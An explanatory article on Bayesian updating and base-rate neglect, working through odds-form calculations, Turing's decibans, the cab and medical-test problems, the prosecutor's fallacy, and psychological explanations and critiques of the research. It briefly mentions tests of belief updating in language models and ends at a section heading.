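# Bayesian updating from a private signal: base rates, likelihood ratios and the errors people and language models make

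## How a prior and a signal combine into a posterior

Bayesian updating means revising a probability in light of new evidence using Bayes' rule, a short formula in probability theory. The rule is named after Thomas Bayes, a British cleric whose essay on it was published in 1764, after his death. It applies when someone has some idea of how likely a thing is and then learns something that bears on it. For example, a doctor knows roughly how common a disease is and then reads a test result, or an investor has a view of a company and then hears a rumour. Statisticians use the rule to draw conclusions from data, and many philosophers treat it as the standard for how a rational person changes her mind. Psychologists and economists use it to assess people's judgments. When a problem supplies every number, the rule gives exactly one correct answer, so an experimenter can measure how far the answers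 of people or language models (AI systems that read and write text) are from it.

The *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. When the hypothesis is about one member of a population ("this patient has the disease"), the prior is often the *base rate*, the share of the population for which it is true. A *signal* is an observation that is more likely under one hypothesis than under another, and a *private signal* is one that only one person or agent has seen. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) uses the simplest version, in which each person privately sees "high" or "low" and the signal matches the true state of the world with the same probability, above one half, whichever state is true.

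The *likelihood* is the probability of the signal if a given hypothesis is true. In ordinary English the word suggests the probability of the hypothesis itself, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls the usage unfortunate but now unavoidable. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the signal if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The *posterior* is the probability of the hypothesis after the signal is received. The *odds* of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its negation. For example, a horse with odds of 7 to 5 in its favour has a 7/12 chance of winning.

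### From conditional probability to the odds form

Write H for the hypothesis and E for the signal. The probability of H given E is, by definition, the probability that both are true divided by the probability that E is true:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

The encyclopedia illustrates this with American mortality. About 275 million Americans were alive on 1 January 2000, and 2.4 million of them died that year, so a randomly chosen American had a 0.87% chance of dying. Of the 16.6 million who were 75 or older, 1.36 million died, or 8.2%. Those 1.36 million made up 57% of the 2.4 million deaths. The two percentages have the same numerator, but the first divides it by the number of people 75 or older and the second by the number of people who died. Mistaking the 57% for the 8.2% is an example of the inverse fallacy.

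Bayes' rule is the conversion from one fraction to the other. The probability that H and E are both true equals P(H | E) × P(E), and it also equals P(E | H) × P(H). Set the two equal, divide by P(E), and the rule appears:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(E), the overall probability of the signal, can be hard to estimate directly. But the hypothesis is either true or false when the signal occurs, so P(E) = P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H). The prior and the two likelihoods are therefore enough to calculate the posterior.

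An even shorter form comes from writing the rule once for H and once for not-H and dividing the first by the second. P(E) cancels, and what remains is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Alan Turing called this the factor principle in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a paper from the Second World War that editors typeset decades later, and said that nearly all uses of probability in cryptography depend on it. In his example, whose facts he called "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate", one man in five dies of heart failure. Two-thirds of those men die in their beds, compared with a quarter of men who die from other causes. The prior odds of heart failure are 1:4. Learning that a man died in his bed gives a likelihood ratio of 2/3 divided by 1/4, or 8/3, so the posterior odds are 2:3, a probability of 40%.

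Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Turing measured evidence in decibans, where one deciban multiplies the odds by the tenth root of ten, about 1.26. Dying in bed adds 4.3 decibans in favor of heart failure. Turing invented statistics for two more facts, that the man's father died of heart failure (3.8 decibans) and that his bedroom was on the ground floor (10 decibans). The three facts total 18.1 decibans. Prior odds of 1:4 are about minus 6 decibans, so the posterior is 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16:1.

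A given signal shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prior, but how much it changes the probability depends on the prior. For example, a likelihood ratio of 4 always adds 6 decibans, yet it raises a prior of 50% to 80% and a prior of 1% to only 3.9%. This probably causes much of the trouble people have with these problems, since they usually have to answer in percentages.

### A symmetric signal, worked in full

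Suppose a hypothesis has a prior of 15% and a signal is right 80% of the time, whether the hypothesis is true or false. (These numbers come from a famous word problem about a taxi and an eyewitness.) The likelihood ratio of a positive signal is 80/20 = 4. Multiplying the prior odds of 15:85 by 4 gives 60:85, so the posterior is 60/145, or 41%. The likelihood ratio of a negative signal is 20/80 = 1/4. This lowers the odds to 15:340, so the posterior is 15/355, or 4.2%.

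The 41% surprises many people. A source that is right four times out of five has spoken in favour of the hypothesis, and the hypothesis is still more likely false than true. The reason is that the prior odds against it, 85:15 or about 5.7 to 1, are stronger than the 4 to 1 that the signal brings. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives the general formula for a symmetric signal with accuracy q and a prior p:

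posterior = 1 / (1 + [(1 − p)/p] × [(1 − q)/q])

A positive signal raises the posterior above 50% only when the source's accuracy, q, is greater than 1 − p, where p is the prior. If the prior is 15%, the source has to be right more than 85% of the time.

A positive signal occurs when the hypothesis is true and the signal is right (0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12) or when the hypothesis is false and the signal is wrong (0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17), so 29% of signals are positive. Negative signals make up the other 71%.

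| Signal | How often it occurs | Posterior | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 29% | 41.4% | 12% |
| Negative | 71% | 4.2% | 3% |
| Together | 100% | | 15% |

The products add up to the prior for any likelihoods and any number of possible signals. Multiplying a posterior by the frequency of its signal gives the share of all cases in which that signal occurs and the hypothesis is true. Every case in which the hypothesis is true comes with exactly one signal, so these shares sum to the share of cases in which the hypothesis is true, which is the prior. Probability theorists call a quantity like this, whose expected next value is its present value, a martingale. Liang explains the intuition by asking why someone who expects to change her mind once she has more information has not done so already.

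Beliefs can still move a lot even though the posterior must equal the prior on average. In the example, the posterior will certainly differ from 15%. It rises by 26 points 29% of the time and falls by 11 points 71% of the time, and these changes balance out. Liang also gives the converse: for any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, some signal would produce it. One could design a signal that moves the 15% to 50% three times in ten and to zero the rest of the time, but no signal can raise it on average.

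But the expectation has to use the updater's own probabilities. Someone who knows the truth can predict which way the belief will move on average. If the hypothesis is true, the positive signal comes 80% of the time and the average posterior is 34%; if it is false, the average is 12%. *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) states the general result that each further observation raises, on average, the belief in whichever hypothesis is true. Weighting the 34% and the 12% by the prior gives 15% again.

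Researchers can use the averaging property to check beliefs even when nobody knows the right posterior. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) sets out one test. The test measures a belief's movement by the square of its change, and its uncertainty by p × (1 − p), which is largest at 50%. For a correct updater, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In the worked example both are 0.028, even though a positive signal alone increases the uncertainty by moving the belief from 15% towards 50%. If a set of recorded beliefs reliably moves by more than its uncertainty falls, the beliefs did not come from Bayesian updating.

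A second test is whether the starting belief predicts the change. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies it to language models, and *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) runs both tests on AI agents. In the second test, a positive slope means that strong beliefs tend to grow stronger, which both papers call entrenchment, and a negative slope means over-reaction. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because someone who ignored every signal would also pass.

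### A rare condition and a fairly good test

Real signals are rarely symmetric. A medical test's *sensitivity* is how often it is positive among people with the condition, and its *false-positive rate* is how often it is positive among people without it. Neither rate determines the other. The likelihood ratio for a positive result is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate.

Suppose a condition has a prevalence of 1%, and a test for it has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 9.6%. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 80/9.6, or about 8.3. The prior odds are 1:99, so the posterior odds are 8.3:99 and the posterior is 7.8%. The long form of Bayes' rule gives the same posterior. True positives make up 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.8% of everyone tested and false positives make up 0.99 × 0.096 = 9.5%, so 7.8% of positive results are true positives. A negative result has a likelihood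 ratio of 20/90.4, or about 0.22, and lowers the probability from 1% to 0.2%.

Because the signal is asymmetric, researchers can tell two errors apart by the answers they produce. A person who ignored the prior entirely (perfect *base-rate neglect*) would take the likelihood ratio of 8.3 as the posterior odds and answer 89%. A person who committed the inverse fallacy would answer with the sensitivity, 80%. With the symmetric signal of the previous example, both errors give 80%, so researchers cannot tell from the answer alone which one was made.

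When a condition is rare, even a more accurate test can leave the posterior low. Liang's example keeps the prevalence at 1% but has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The likelihood ratio is 19, and a person who tests positive still has only a 16% chance of having the condition. Since the prior odds are 1:99, the signal needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to bring the posterior to 50%. With a sensitivity of 80%, that would take a false-positive rate of about 0.8%, a twelfth of the rate in the earlier example. Even a test that never missed a case would need a false-positive rate of about 1%, so a positive result for a rare condition is strong evidence of the condition only if the test rarely gives false positives.

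### What the calculation takes for granted

The posterior is only as accurate as the base rate, which has to come from the right population, and Bayes' rule does not determine which population that is. For a diagnosis, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes the base rate as the frequency of the disorder in the most relevant sub-population to which the patient belongs. Turing's example was Adolf Hitler's chance of living to 70. If all one knows is that Hitler is a man, and 20% of men reach that age, the probability is 20%; if one also knows that he is already 52, it is about 50%. In the test example, a 1% prevalence may be right for people screened at random. But if the patient came in with symptoms, and 10% of such patients have the condition, the same positive result gives odds of 8.3:9, or a probability of 48% instead of 7.8%.

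One also has to know how the signal came about. Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, discuss an old puzzle in which two of three prisoners, A, B and C, will be executed. A does not know which two, so his chance of survival is one in three. He asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer says "B". The survivor must now be A or C, but whether A's chance has risen to one half depends on how the jailer chooses a name when both B and C will die.

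Suppose the jailer tosses a coin to decide which name to give when B and C are both to die. If A survives, the jailer says "B" half the time. If A is to die, the jailer also says "B" half the time, namely when C is the one who survives. The likelihood ratio is 1, so A learns nothing about his own fate. Now suppose the jailer avoids naming C whenever he can, and A again hears "B". If A survives, the jailer always says "B", but if A is to die, the jailer still says it only half the time. The likelihood ratio is 2, so A's odds of surviving rise from 1:2 to 1:1, a chance of one half.

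*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) illustrates this with a die. After the roll, someone announces either "it is between 1 and 4" or "it is between 3 and 6". If the roll is a 3 or a 4, both statements are true and a coin toss decides which one is announced. On hearing "between 1 and 4", most people would give the number 3 a probability of a quarter. The correct figure is a sixth, because a 1 or a 2 always leads to that announcement and a 3 does so only half the time. Updating only on the fact a message states is safe when the message was equally probable under every possibility it leaves open, but Grünwald and Halpern show that this condition holds rather rarely. The designer of an experiment can fix the process that selects the message and announce it, but outside the laboratory that process is often what people know least about.

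The likelihood ratios of several signals can be multiplied only if the signals are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Turing required both conditions, among the men who died of heart failure and among those who did not. The signals need not be independent overall. In the symmetric example, the chance of a positive signal is 29% at the start, and after one positive signal the chance that a second source will also be positive is 45%, because the hypothesis is now more probable. The ratios can still be multiplied as long as the second source makes its mistakes independently of the first.

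If two positive signals are independent given whether the hypothesis is true, they take the odds from 15:85 to 240:85, a posterior of 74%. One positive and one negative signal cancel and leave the prior unchanged, so for symmetric signals of equal accuracy only the difference between the numbers of positive and negative signals matters, as Bikhchandani and colleagues note. If the second source merely copied the first, its report was certain to agree whether or not the hypothesis is true, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior stays at 41%, its value after the first signal. If the second source copies half the time and looks for itself otherwise, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the posterior is 51%. In practice, independence is often an approximation. Turing treated successive letters of a ciphertext as independent pieces of evidence and remarked that this was "not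 quite correct", though useful.

An example in the same paper shows why overlooked hypotheses matter. Three intercepted messages all have V as their 17th letter and G as their 18th, which might be a rule of the cipher. Turing guessed the prior probability of such a rule at 1 in 5,000,000. Without a rule, each message has a 1 in 676 chance of having VG in that position, so three of them give a likelihood ratio of 676 cubed, or roughly 309 million. The posterior odds are about 60:1 in favour of the rule. Turing then called this argument to some extent fallacious, because it allows only for a strict rule or pure chance. VG might, for instance, stand for a common pair such as TH in a simple substitution cipher. The comparison between the rule and chance still holds, but 60:1 can't be taken as the odds that the rule exists, because any omitted hypothesis can only add to the odds against each of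 the two.

Strong evidence can thus overcome a prior of one in five million, but it can't change a prior of zero, because odds of zero multiplied by any finite likelihood ratio are still zero. On the log-odds scale, a prior of zero is minus infinity, and adding a finite number of decibans leaves it there. A prior of 1 can't change either, because the term for "not H" drops out of the denominator and the posterior is 1 again. If a signal arrives that a supposedly certain hypothesis rules out, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Many Bayesians therefore reserve probabilities of 0 and 1 for matters of logic and assign everything else a probability between them.

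### The betting argument

Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, points out that Bayes' rule as mathematics only relates probabilities to one another, so a norm telling people to revise their beliefs by it needs a separate justification. The best-known justification is about bets, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits it to the philosopher David Lewis. In the symmetric example, the rule gives 41% after a positive signal, and someone who plans to move to 80% instead can be made to lose money whatever the signal. Before the signal comes, she sells a bookmaker a ticket worth $1 if the hypothesis is true, for 41 cents, on the understanding that the sale lapses if the signal is negative. She also pays 11 cents for a second ticket, which returns 39 cents if the signal is positive. Both prices are fair by her own probabilities. If the signal is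 negative, she loses the 11 cents. If it is positive, she buys the first ticket back for 80 cents, which is now her fair price, and loses 39 cents on it. The second ticket returns those 39 cents, so she is again down the 11 cents she paid for it. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a *Dutch book*. A companion theorem shows that people who follow the rule are safe from this kind of Dutch book. The argument applies only to someone who has settled on her deviant plan in advance, and it assumes that the possible signals exclude one another and cover every case. Being exposed to such a loss is also not obviously irrational, since she could always decline to bet. Defenders reply that the bets merely expose a conflict between her present conditional probabilities and her plan. Gallow rejects the argument outright, holding that Dutch books spread over time do not validly establish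 the rule.

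## Word problems with a stated base rate

The clinical psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen warned in 1955 that clinicians tended to ignore base rates and judge tests by their hit rates alone (cited in Bar-Hillel, 1977, *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*). These clinicians trusted a rare result, such as "suicidal", as much as a common one. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, psychologists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, ran the first controlled experiment on this error almost twenty years later.

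### Engineers and lawyers

In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told 85 people that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short description of each. Another 86 people were told there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the hundred, and judged the probability that each man was an engineer. They could earn a bonus by coming close to the estimates of an expert panel. One of the men was Jack, a careful and conservative 45-year-old with four children, whose hobbies included carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

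Nobody knows the likelihood ratio of Jack's description, but the design gets round this by comparing the two groups. Whatever the ratio is, it multiplies the prior odds in both groups, so it cancels when one group's posterior odds are the numerator and the other's the denominator:

(70/30 × likelihood ratio) / (30/70 × likelihood ratio) = (7/3) / (3/7) = 5.44

Swapping the base rates should therefore change the odds by a factor of 5.4 for every description. If the group told there are 30 engineers gives a man a 50% chance of being an engineer, the group told there are 70 should give him an 84% chance. If the first group's estimate is 20%, the second group's should be 58%.

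The averages over the five descriptions were 50% and 55%. The difference was statistically reliable, so the base rate had some influence. But the corresponding odds differ by a factor of only 1.2, and for each description the typical answers were closer to no effect than to the effect Bayes' rule requires.

When participants knew nothing about the man, they used the base rate correctly, answering 30% in one group and 70% in the other. They were also asked about Dick, a married man of 30 with high ability and motivation who was popular with his colleagues. Kahneman and Tversky wrote this description to carry no information about his profession, so the right answers were still 30% and 70%. The median answer was 50% in both groups, so the uninformative description had led participants to ignore the base rate.

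### The cab problem

Kahneman and Tversky devised the other famous problem in 1972, and it includes every number needed for the answer. In a city, 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night, and a witness says it was Green. The court tests the witness under similar conditions and finds that he identifies each colour correctly about 80% of the time. What is the chance that the cab was Green? The numbers are the same as in the symmetric example worked out earlier, so Bayes' rule gives 41%.

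When Bar-Hillel gave the problem to 52 people, the median answer was 80%, which was also the most common answer, given by 36% of them. Only about one in ten gave an answer close to 41%. Across three studies with a total of 147 people, the median and most common answer were also 80%. Lack of effort isn't an obvious explanation, since most people in Bar-Hillel's larger study were applicants to the Hebrew University who answered the problems as part of their entrance exam.

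The result does not depend on the details of the story. Researchers gave the witness's evidence before the base rate, swapped the colours, asked for the chance that the witness was wrong, and replaced the figures with phrases such as "most of the cabs". They also varied the base rate and the witness's accuracy. Across about 350 participants, the typical answer always followed the witness. In one version the witness named the more common colour. Bayes' rule then gives 96%, so someone who answers 80% is too cautious. Neglecting a base rate leads to overconfidence only when the base rate and the signal point in opposite directions.

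Green cabs are rare, so most of the cabs the witness calls "Green" are in fact Blue. Bar-Hillel spells out the tempting argument for 80%, which is that the witness is right about colours 80% of the time, so there is an 80% chance that he is right this time.

Many people seem to regard the base rate as irrelevant. The psychologists Don Lyon and Paul Slovic asked participants to choose among written arguments that only the base rate mattered, that only the witness mattered, or that both did. Half chose the argument for the witness alone, though the correct one was that both mattered. Max Hammerton left the base rate out of a similar problem, and his participants showed no sign of noticing.

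### Different errors that give the same answer

An answer of 80% to the cab problem can come from perfect neglect of the base rate or from the inverse fallacy. The two errors give different answers to the earlier medical test problem, which has a prevalence of 1%, a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 9.6%.

Someone may also underweight the prior without ignoring it. We can model this by raising the prior odds to a power b before multiplying by the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule has b = 1, complete neglect of the prior has b = 0, and the table uses b = ½ as an example. People also sometimes subtract the false-positive rate from the sensitivity, or give the base rate as their answer.

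| What the person does | Cab problem | Medical test |
|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 41% | 7.8% |
| Gives the prior half its weight | 63% | 46% |
| Gives the prior no weight | 80% | 89% |
| Inverts the hit rate or sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Inverts the error rate or false-positive rate | 80% | 90% |
| Subtracts one rate from the other | 60% | 70% |
| Answers with the base rate alone | 15% | 1% |

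The medical test problem can show which error people made only if researchers report the exact answers. McNair and Feeney (2014), in *When does information about causal structure improve statistical reasoning?*, note that most answers to the problem in one well-known experiment lay between 70% and 90%. Subtraction, the inverse fallacy and perfect neglect of the base rate all give answers in that range.

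Some people make the mistake in the fifth row of the table, reading a false-positive rate as the share of positive results that are false. Krynski (2006), in *The Role of Temporal Factors and Prior Knowledge in Causal Learning*, used a version with a false-positive rate of 6% and counted very high answers as base-rate neglect. Most of these answers were 94%, which is 100 minus 6. Krynski suggests that these people had misread the 6% more than they had forgotten the base rate. Their answer would have been correct if 6% of positive results were false. With the numbers in the table, this mistake gives 90%, one percentage point from the answer given by complete base-rate neglect, so even the asymmetric test does not separate every pair of errors well.

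Another of Bar-Hillel's problems gives better evidence that people neglect the base rate itself. Participants were told that 80% of young adults are married and that suicide is three times as frequent among single people as among married people, then asked how many of 100 suicides were single. Multiplying the prior odds of 20:80 by the likelihood ratio of 3 gives odds of 60:80, or 43%. Of 37 participants, 43% answered 75%, which is the result of using the 3:1 ratio and ignoring the prior. The problem doesn't mention 75%, so nobody could have reached it by inverting a stated probability. The answers were much the same when Bar-Hillel gave the two groups' suicide rates as explicit percentages, which suggests that participants hadn't just misread the problem as saying that three times as many single people as married people die by suicide, a reading that would make 75% correct.

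### The prosecutor's fallacy

In 1987 William Thompson and Edward Schumann named the courtroom form of the inverse fallacy the *prosecutor's fallacy*. Suppose the culprit left blood of a type that 10% of people have, and the defendant has that type. A prosecutor argues that an innocent man had only a 10% chance of matching, so the defendant is 90% likely to be guilty. This confuses the probability of a match given innocence with the probability of innocence given a match, much as Krynski's participants may have done with the 6%. If the culprit is one of 1,000 townspeople and there is no other evidence, about 100 innocent people also match, and the defendant is only about 1% likely to be guilty.

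Thompson and Schumann also named the *defense attorney's fallacy*, the mistake of concluding that the match is worthless because a hundred other people share it. The match multiplies the odds of guilt by ten, which is not enough for a conviction but could matter a lot alongside other evidence.

The best-known case is that of Sally Clark, a British woman who was convicted in 1999 of murdering her two baby sons. The paediatrician Roy Meadow testified that the chance of two natural cot deaths in the family was about 1 in 73 million. This figure is easily mistaken for the chance that she was innocent, which depends on how rare two natural deaths are compared with double murder, also an extremely rare event. The mathematician Ray Hill later estimated that double cot deaths are between 4.5 and 9 times as frequent as double murders. If those were the only two explanations, the prior probability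 of murder would have been between 10% and 18%. Meadow's figure was also too small, because it treated the deaths as independent when families may share a risk. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2003, after finding that a pathologist had withheld evidence.

### Why people leave the base rate out

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was *representativeness*, the tendency to judge how likely someone is to belong to a group by how closely he resembles its typical member. Jack resembles an engineer just as closely whether the sample contains 30 engineers or 70, so people who judge only by resemblance ignore the base rate.

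Kahneman and Tversky tested whether people judge likelihood by similarity, using a sketch of Tom W., a tidy, intelligent and unsociable student with a taste for corny puns. One group ranked nine fields of graduate study by how similar Tom was to their typical students. Another group, of 114 psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely he was to be studying them. The two groups' average rankings had a correlation of 0.97, while the likelihood ranking had a correlation of −0.65 with a third group's estimates of the fields' sizes. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, although the third group estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. The sketch could justify that judgment if it were strong enough evidence, but the students had been told it came from projective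 personality tests, and they expected predictions from such tests to pick the right field only 23% of the time.

In a follow-up with five sketches of schoolboys, Kahneman and Tversky told one group that predictions like theirs were right 55% of the time and another that they were right 27% of the time. The second group was less confident, but its rankings were no closer to the base rates. This is stronger evidence of base-rate neglect than the Tom W. result, because the prior should count for more when the signal is less reliable, whatever one thinks of a particular sketch.

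Representativeness explains the cab problem less well. Bar-Hillel points out that the witness's report does not require any judgment of resemblance, since the problem states the witness's accuracy outright. Richard Nisbett and colleagues held that people neglect pallid statistics in favor of concrete, vivid information about a case. This also fits the cab problem less well, because "the witness is right 80% of the time" is itself a fairly pallid statistic.

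Bar-Hillel proposed instead that people rank information by how relevant it seems, let the more relevant information dominate, and combine two pieces only when they seem about equally relevant. Information seems more relevant when it is about the specific case rather than a population, or when it looks like a cause of the outcome. Her journal article, also called *The base-rate fallacy in probability judgments* (1980), presents the same account.

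To show that people can combine two uncertain sources, she added a second witness. In the first version, a witness who is right 80% of the time said Green and one who is right 70% of the time said Blue. Of 27 people, 14 put the chance of Green at 55%, halfway between the 80% and the 30% that the two reports imply separately. In the second version, both witnesses said Green, and 24 of 29 people answered 75%. So people used both reports, but they averaged them. If the witnesses err independently, Bayes' rule gives 23% in the first version and 62% in the second. Averaging ignores the base rate, and it also misses that agreeing witnesses strengthen each other's evidence. With a 50:50 base rate, two reports of Green would give 90%.

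Bar-Hillel then made the base rate look more relevant. In one problem, a pumping station has two motors, and motor B has caused 15% of past breakdowns. After a new breakdown, a device that is right 80% of the time indicates motor B. The numbers are the same as in the cab problem, but the base rate now describes the particular motor. The median answer of 39 people was 40%. In another problem, she made the signal look less relevant. The victim heard an intercom in the cab but did not see the cab, and 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue cabs have intercoms. The median answer of 35 people was 48%.

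Both medians are close to 41%, but this may be partly luck. The plain average of 15% and 80% is 47.5%, and the two-witness problems show that people do average. In other problems of the same kind, the medians ranged from 38% to 75%. Across all seven problems, 80% was the most common answer, given by 44 of 220 people. The experiments support the claim that relevance affects whether people use a base rate, but they are much weaker evidence that people who use one follow Bayes' rule. Bar-Hillel also had no theory of what makes information seem relevant, and her participants never rated its relevance directly.

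Tversky and Kahneman (1982), in *Evidential impact of base rates*, made a similar distinction between causal and incidental base rates. In their causal version of the cab problem, the two companies are about equal in size, but one has 85% of the accidents, which suggests that its drivers are reckless. The median answer fell from 80% to 60%.

That result has not held up well. Sloman (2003), in *Causal Models can be Used to Predict Base-Rate Neglect*, gave the causal version to 161 people online and the original to 176. Both groups had a median answer of 75% and a most common answer of 80%. Sloman also asked each person which facts in the story would change their belief about the others. The median answer was about 80% among people who said that the witness mattered to the cab's colour but the base rate did not. Among those who said that both mattered, the medians ranged from 46% to 68%, depending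 on the version and the order of the questions. This fits the relevance account, though it can't show that people's beliefs about relevance came before their answers. Sloman also concedes that people who answered "yes" may have had a looser connection in mind than a causal one.

Krynski's explanation, which he and Joshua Tenenbaum published in a 2007 article, builds on the same idea. People first construct a causal model of the situation, then try to attach each statistic to a part of it, and then work out an answer. The base rate of cancer fits easily, since cancer causes positive mammograms, but the false-positive rate is hard to place because it describes positive results that seem to have no cause. On this view, the difficulty comes from the false-positive rate rather than the base rate.

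More people solved a base-rate problem correctly when it gave a cause for the false positives. One group read that 2% of women have breast cancer, that most of these get a positive mammogram, and that a woman without cancer has a 6% chance of a positive result. Another group read instead that 6% of women without cancer have a harmless cyst that looks like a tumour on the X-ray. The correct answer is about 25% in both versions. Of the 76 people given only the false-positive rate, 16 answered correctly and 19 gave an answer high enough to count as base-rate neglect. Of the 79 told about the cyst, 31 answered correctly and 3 gave an answer that high. A second experiment left out the description of how a cyst misleads the X-ray and required a harder calculation. Correct answers rose from 4 of 29 without the cyst to 11 of 30 with it.

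McNair and Feeney found a weaker effect in Belfast. When 64 people had to remember a pattern of dots while solving the problems, a stated cause reduced base-rate neglect but produced no more correct answers. Without the memory task, 100 people solved four problems each, and the stated cause raised the average number of roughly correct answers, meaning those within five points, from 0.8 to 1.6. Among those who had to produce a figure instead of choosing from a list, the rate of such answers rose from 11% to 24%. Hardly anyone was exactly right in either condition. McNair and Feeney suggest that populations may differ in how accurately they reason, which is plausible because many of Krynski's participants were students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

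Stating a cause for false positives seems to help people understand what a false-positive rate means, but most still get the problem wrong. Difficulty understanding that rate also can't fully explain the results of the engineer and lawyer study, where nobody had to interpret one.

### Is 41% the only right answer?

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that the experimenters, not their participants, had made the mistake. He thought the prior should depend on how prone this cab was to have such an accident, not on the share of Green cabs in the city, and nothing in the story suggests that Green and Blue cabs differ in how prone they are. Cohen gave the example of a patient who has one of two diseases, the first 19 times as common as the second. A test that is right 80% of the time indicates the rarer one. Cohen thought the patient should go by the test, since a patient cares about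 his own case and not about success over many patients.

Cohen is right that fleet shares may be the wrong base rate. If one company's cabs drive mostly at night, its share of the cabs on the road at the time would be better. But some prior is needed, and an answer of 80% assumes a 50:50 prior, which the story supports even less than 15:85. In the medical example the odds are 4 to 19, so a patient who accepts the test result has an 83% chance of being treated for the wrong disease. Caring only about his own case is no reason to prefer the treatment that is probably wrong for him. The causal version of the cab problem largely meets Cohen's complaint, since its base rate concerns accidents rather than cabs, and people still answered 60% or 75%.

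People may also treat the cab problem as a question about blame. Sloman describes an experiment by Gary Wells about a bus accident in which the only evidence was one company's share of the traffic. Participants used the share to judge the probability that the company was responsible, but they refused to find against it on that basis, as courts also do. Someone who reads the cab problem as a juror might leave out the base rate on principle, although the question asks for a probability.

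Michael Birnbaum raised a more technical objection in 1983. In Tversky and Kahneman's later wording, the court tested the witness on equal numbers of Blue and Green cabs. But most cabs on the street are Blue, and a witness who knows this will want a clearer view before he says "Green". His reports already take account of the base rate, so anyone who applies it again counts it twice. Birnbaum used signal detection theory, the standard model of how people tell similar things apart in noise. According to Krynski's summary, the reports of a witness who adapts optimally remain about 80% reliable over a wide range of base rates.

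A calculation with the cab problem's numbers shows how much this can matter. The calculation assumes that the noise is normally distributed and that a witness who scores 80% on an even mix of cabs adjusts to minimise errors when 15% are Green. He then recognises only about 42% of Green cabs, but he calls a Blue cab "Green" only 3% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a "Green" report rises from 4 to about 14, and the posterior probability that the cab was Green rises from 41% to 71%.

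So the 41% answer assumes that the error rates from the court's test held on the night of the accident. Most readers would probably take the problem that way, and Bar-Hillel's wording suggests it, since it gives the same accuracy for each colour and doesn't mention the mix of cabs in the test. She had noted in 1977 that for each colour report to stay equally trustworthy, the witness would need a complicated set of response biases that changed with the base rate. Probably few participants had such a witness in mind, and Krynski calls this reading of their answers speculative. He also wrote a version that avoids the problem, in which a fifth of the cabs of each colour have faded to look like the other colour and the witness correctly reports what he sees. Birnbaum's objection also doesn't apply to problems without a witness, such as the suicide problem.

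The engineer and lawyer study also assumes that participants believed the descriptions were drawn at random. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, argue that random sampling is crucial to whether people see the task as a problem about revising a probability. Kahneman and Tversky told participants that the sampling was random, but gave them no other evidence of it. Someone who suspected that the experimenters had picked Jack because he sounds like an engineer would have had good reason to disregard the 30:70 base rate. The factor of 5.4 is correct for anyone who believed the instructions, but the study does not show how many did.

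Jonathan Koehler's 1996 literature review was the broadest attack. Koehler argued that people almost always give base rates some weight, so it is an exaggeration to say they "ignore" them. He also argued that few real tasks fit Bayes' rule well enough for an experimenter to call an answer wrong without knowing the person's goals and assumptions. The first point is correct, and Kahneman and Tversky's own data support it, since the shift from 50% to 55% was reliable. But that shift was still far too small, so the objection applies to the word "ignore" and not to the finding. The second point is strong for judgments outside the laboratory, where the right base rate is often unclear, but much weaker for a problem that states the prevalence, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate, and asks only what a positive result means.

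### What one answer per person can show

Most of these studies took one answer from each person, or a few answers to very different problems. Such data can show that a group's answers hardly respond to a base rate, but not how much weight each person gives it. A median of 60% could come from people who all underweight the base rate, or from a mixture of people who ignore it, people who average the numbers in the problem and people who guess. The spread of answers in Sloman's data suggests a mixture, since 35% of the 337 people answered exactly 80% and six answered 41%.

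The experiment's design also affects how large the neglect appears. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, in *Mental Models and Learning*, report from Koehler's review that people generally respond more to base rates when the same person sees several different ones. A person who reads about 30 engineers and later about 70 can see that the number is supposed to matter, a hint missing for someone who sees only one of them. A single question is closer to the position of a juror or a patient, who meets one base rate once, while a series of questions is better for finding out whether people know that base rates are relevant.

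A first answer to an unfamiliar puzzle also doesn't show what people would do with practice, or with training like that of physicians. Participants in the studies above never learned the cab's colour. Esponda and colleagues ran an experiment with the cab problem's numbers in which participants learned the outcome after each of 200 rounds.

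## Medical test results, in percentages and in counts of cases

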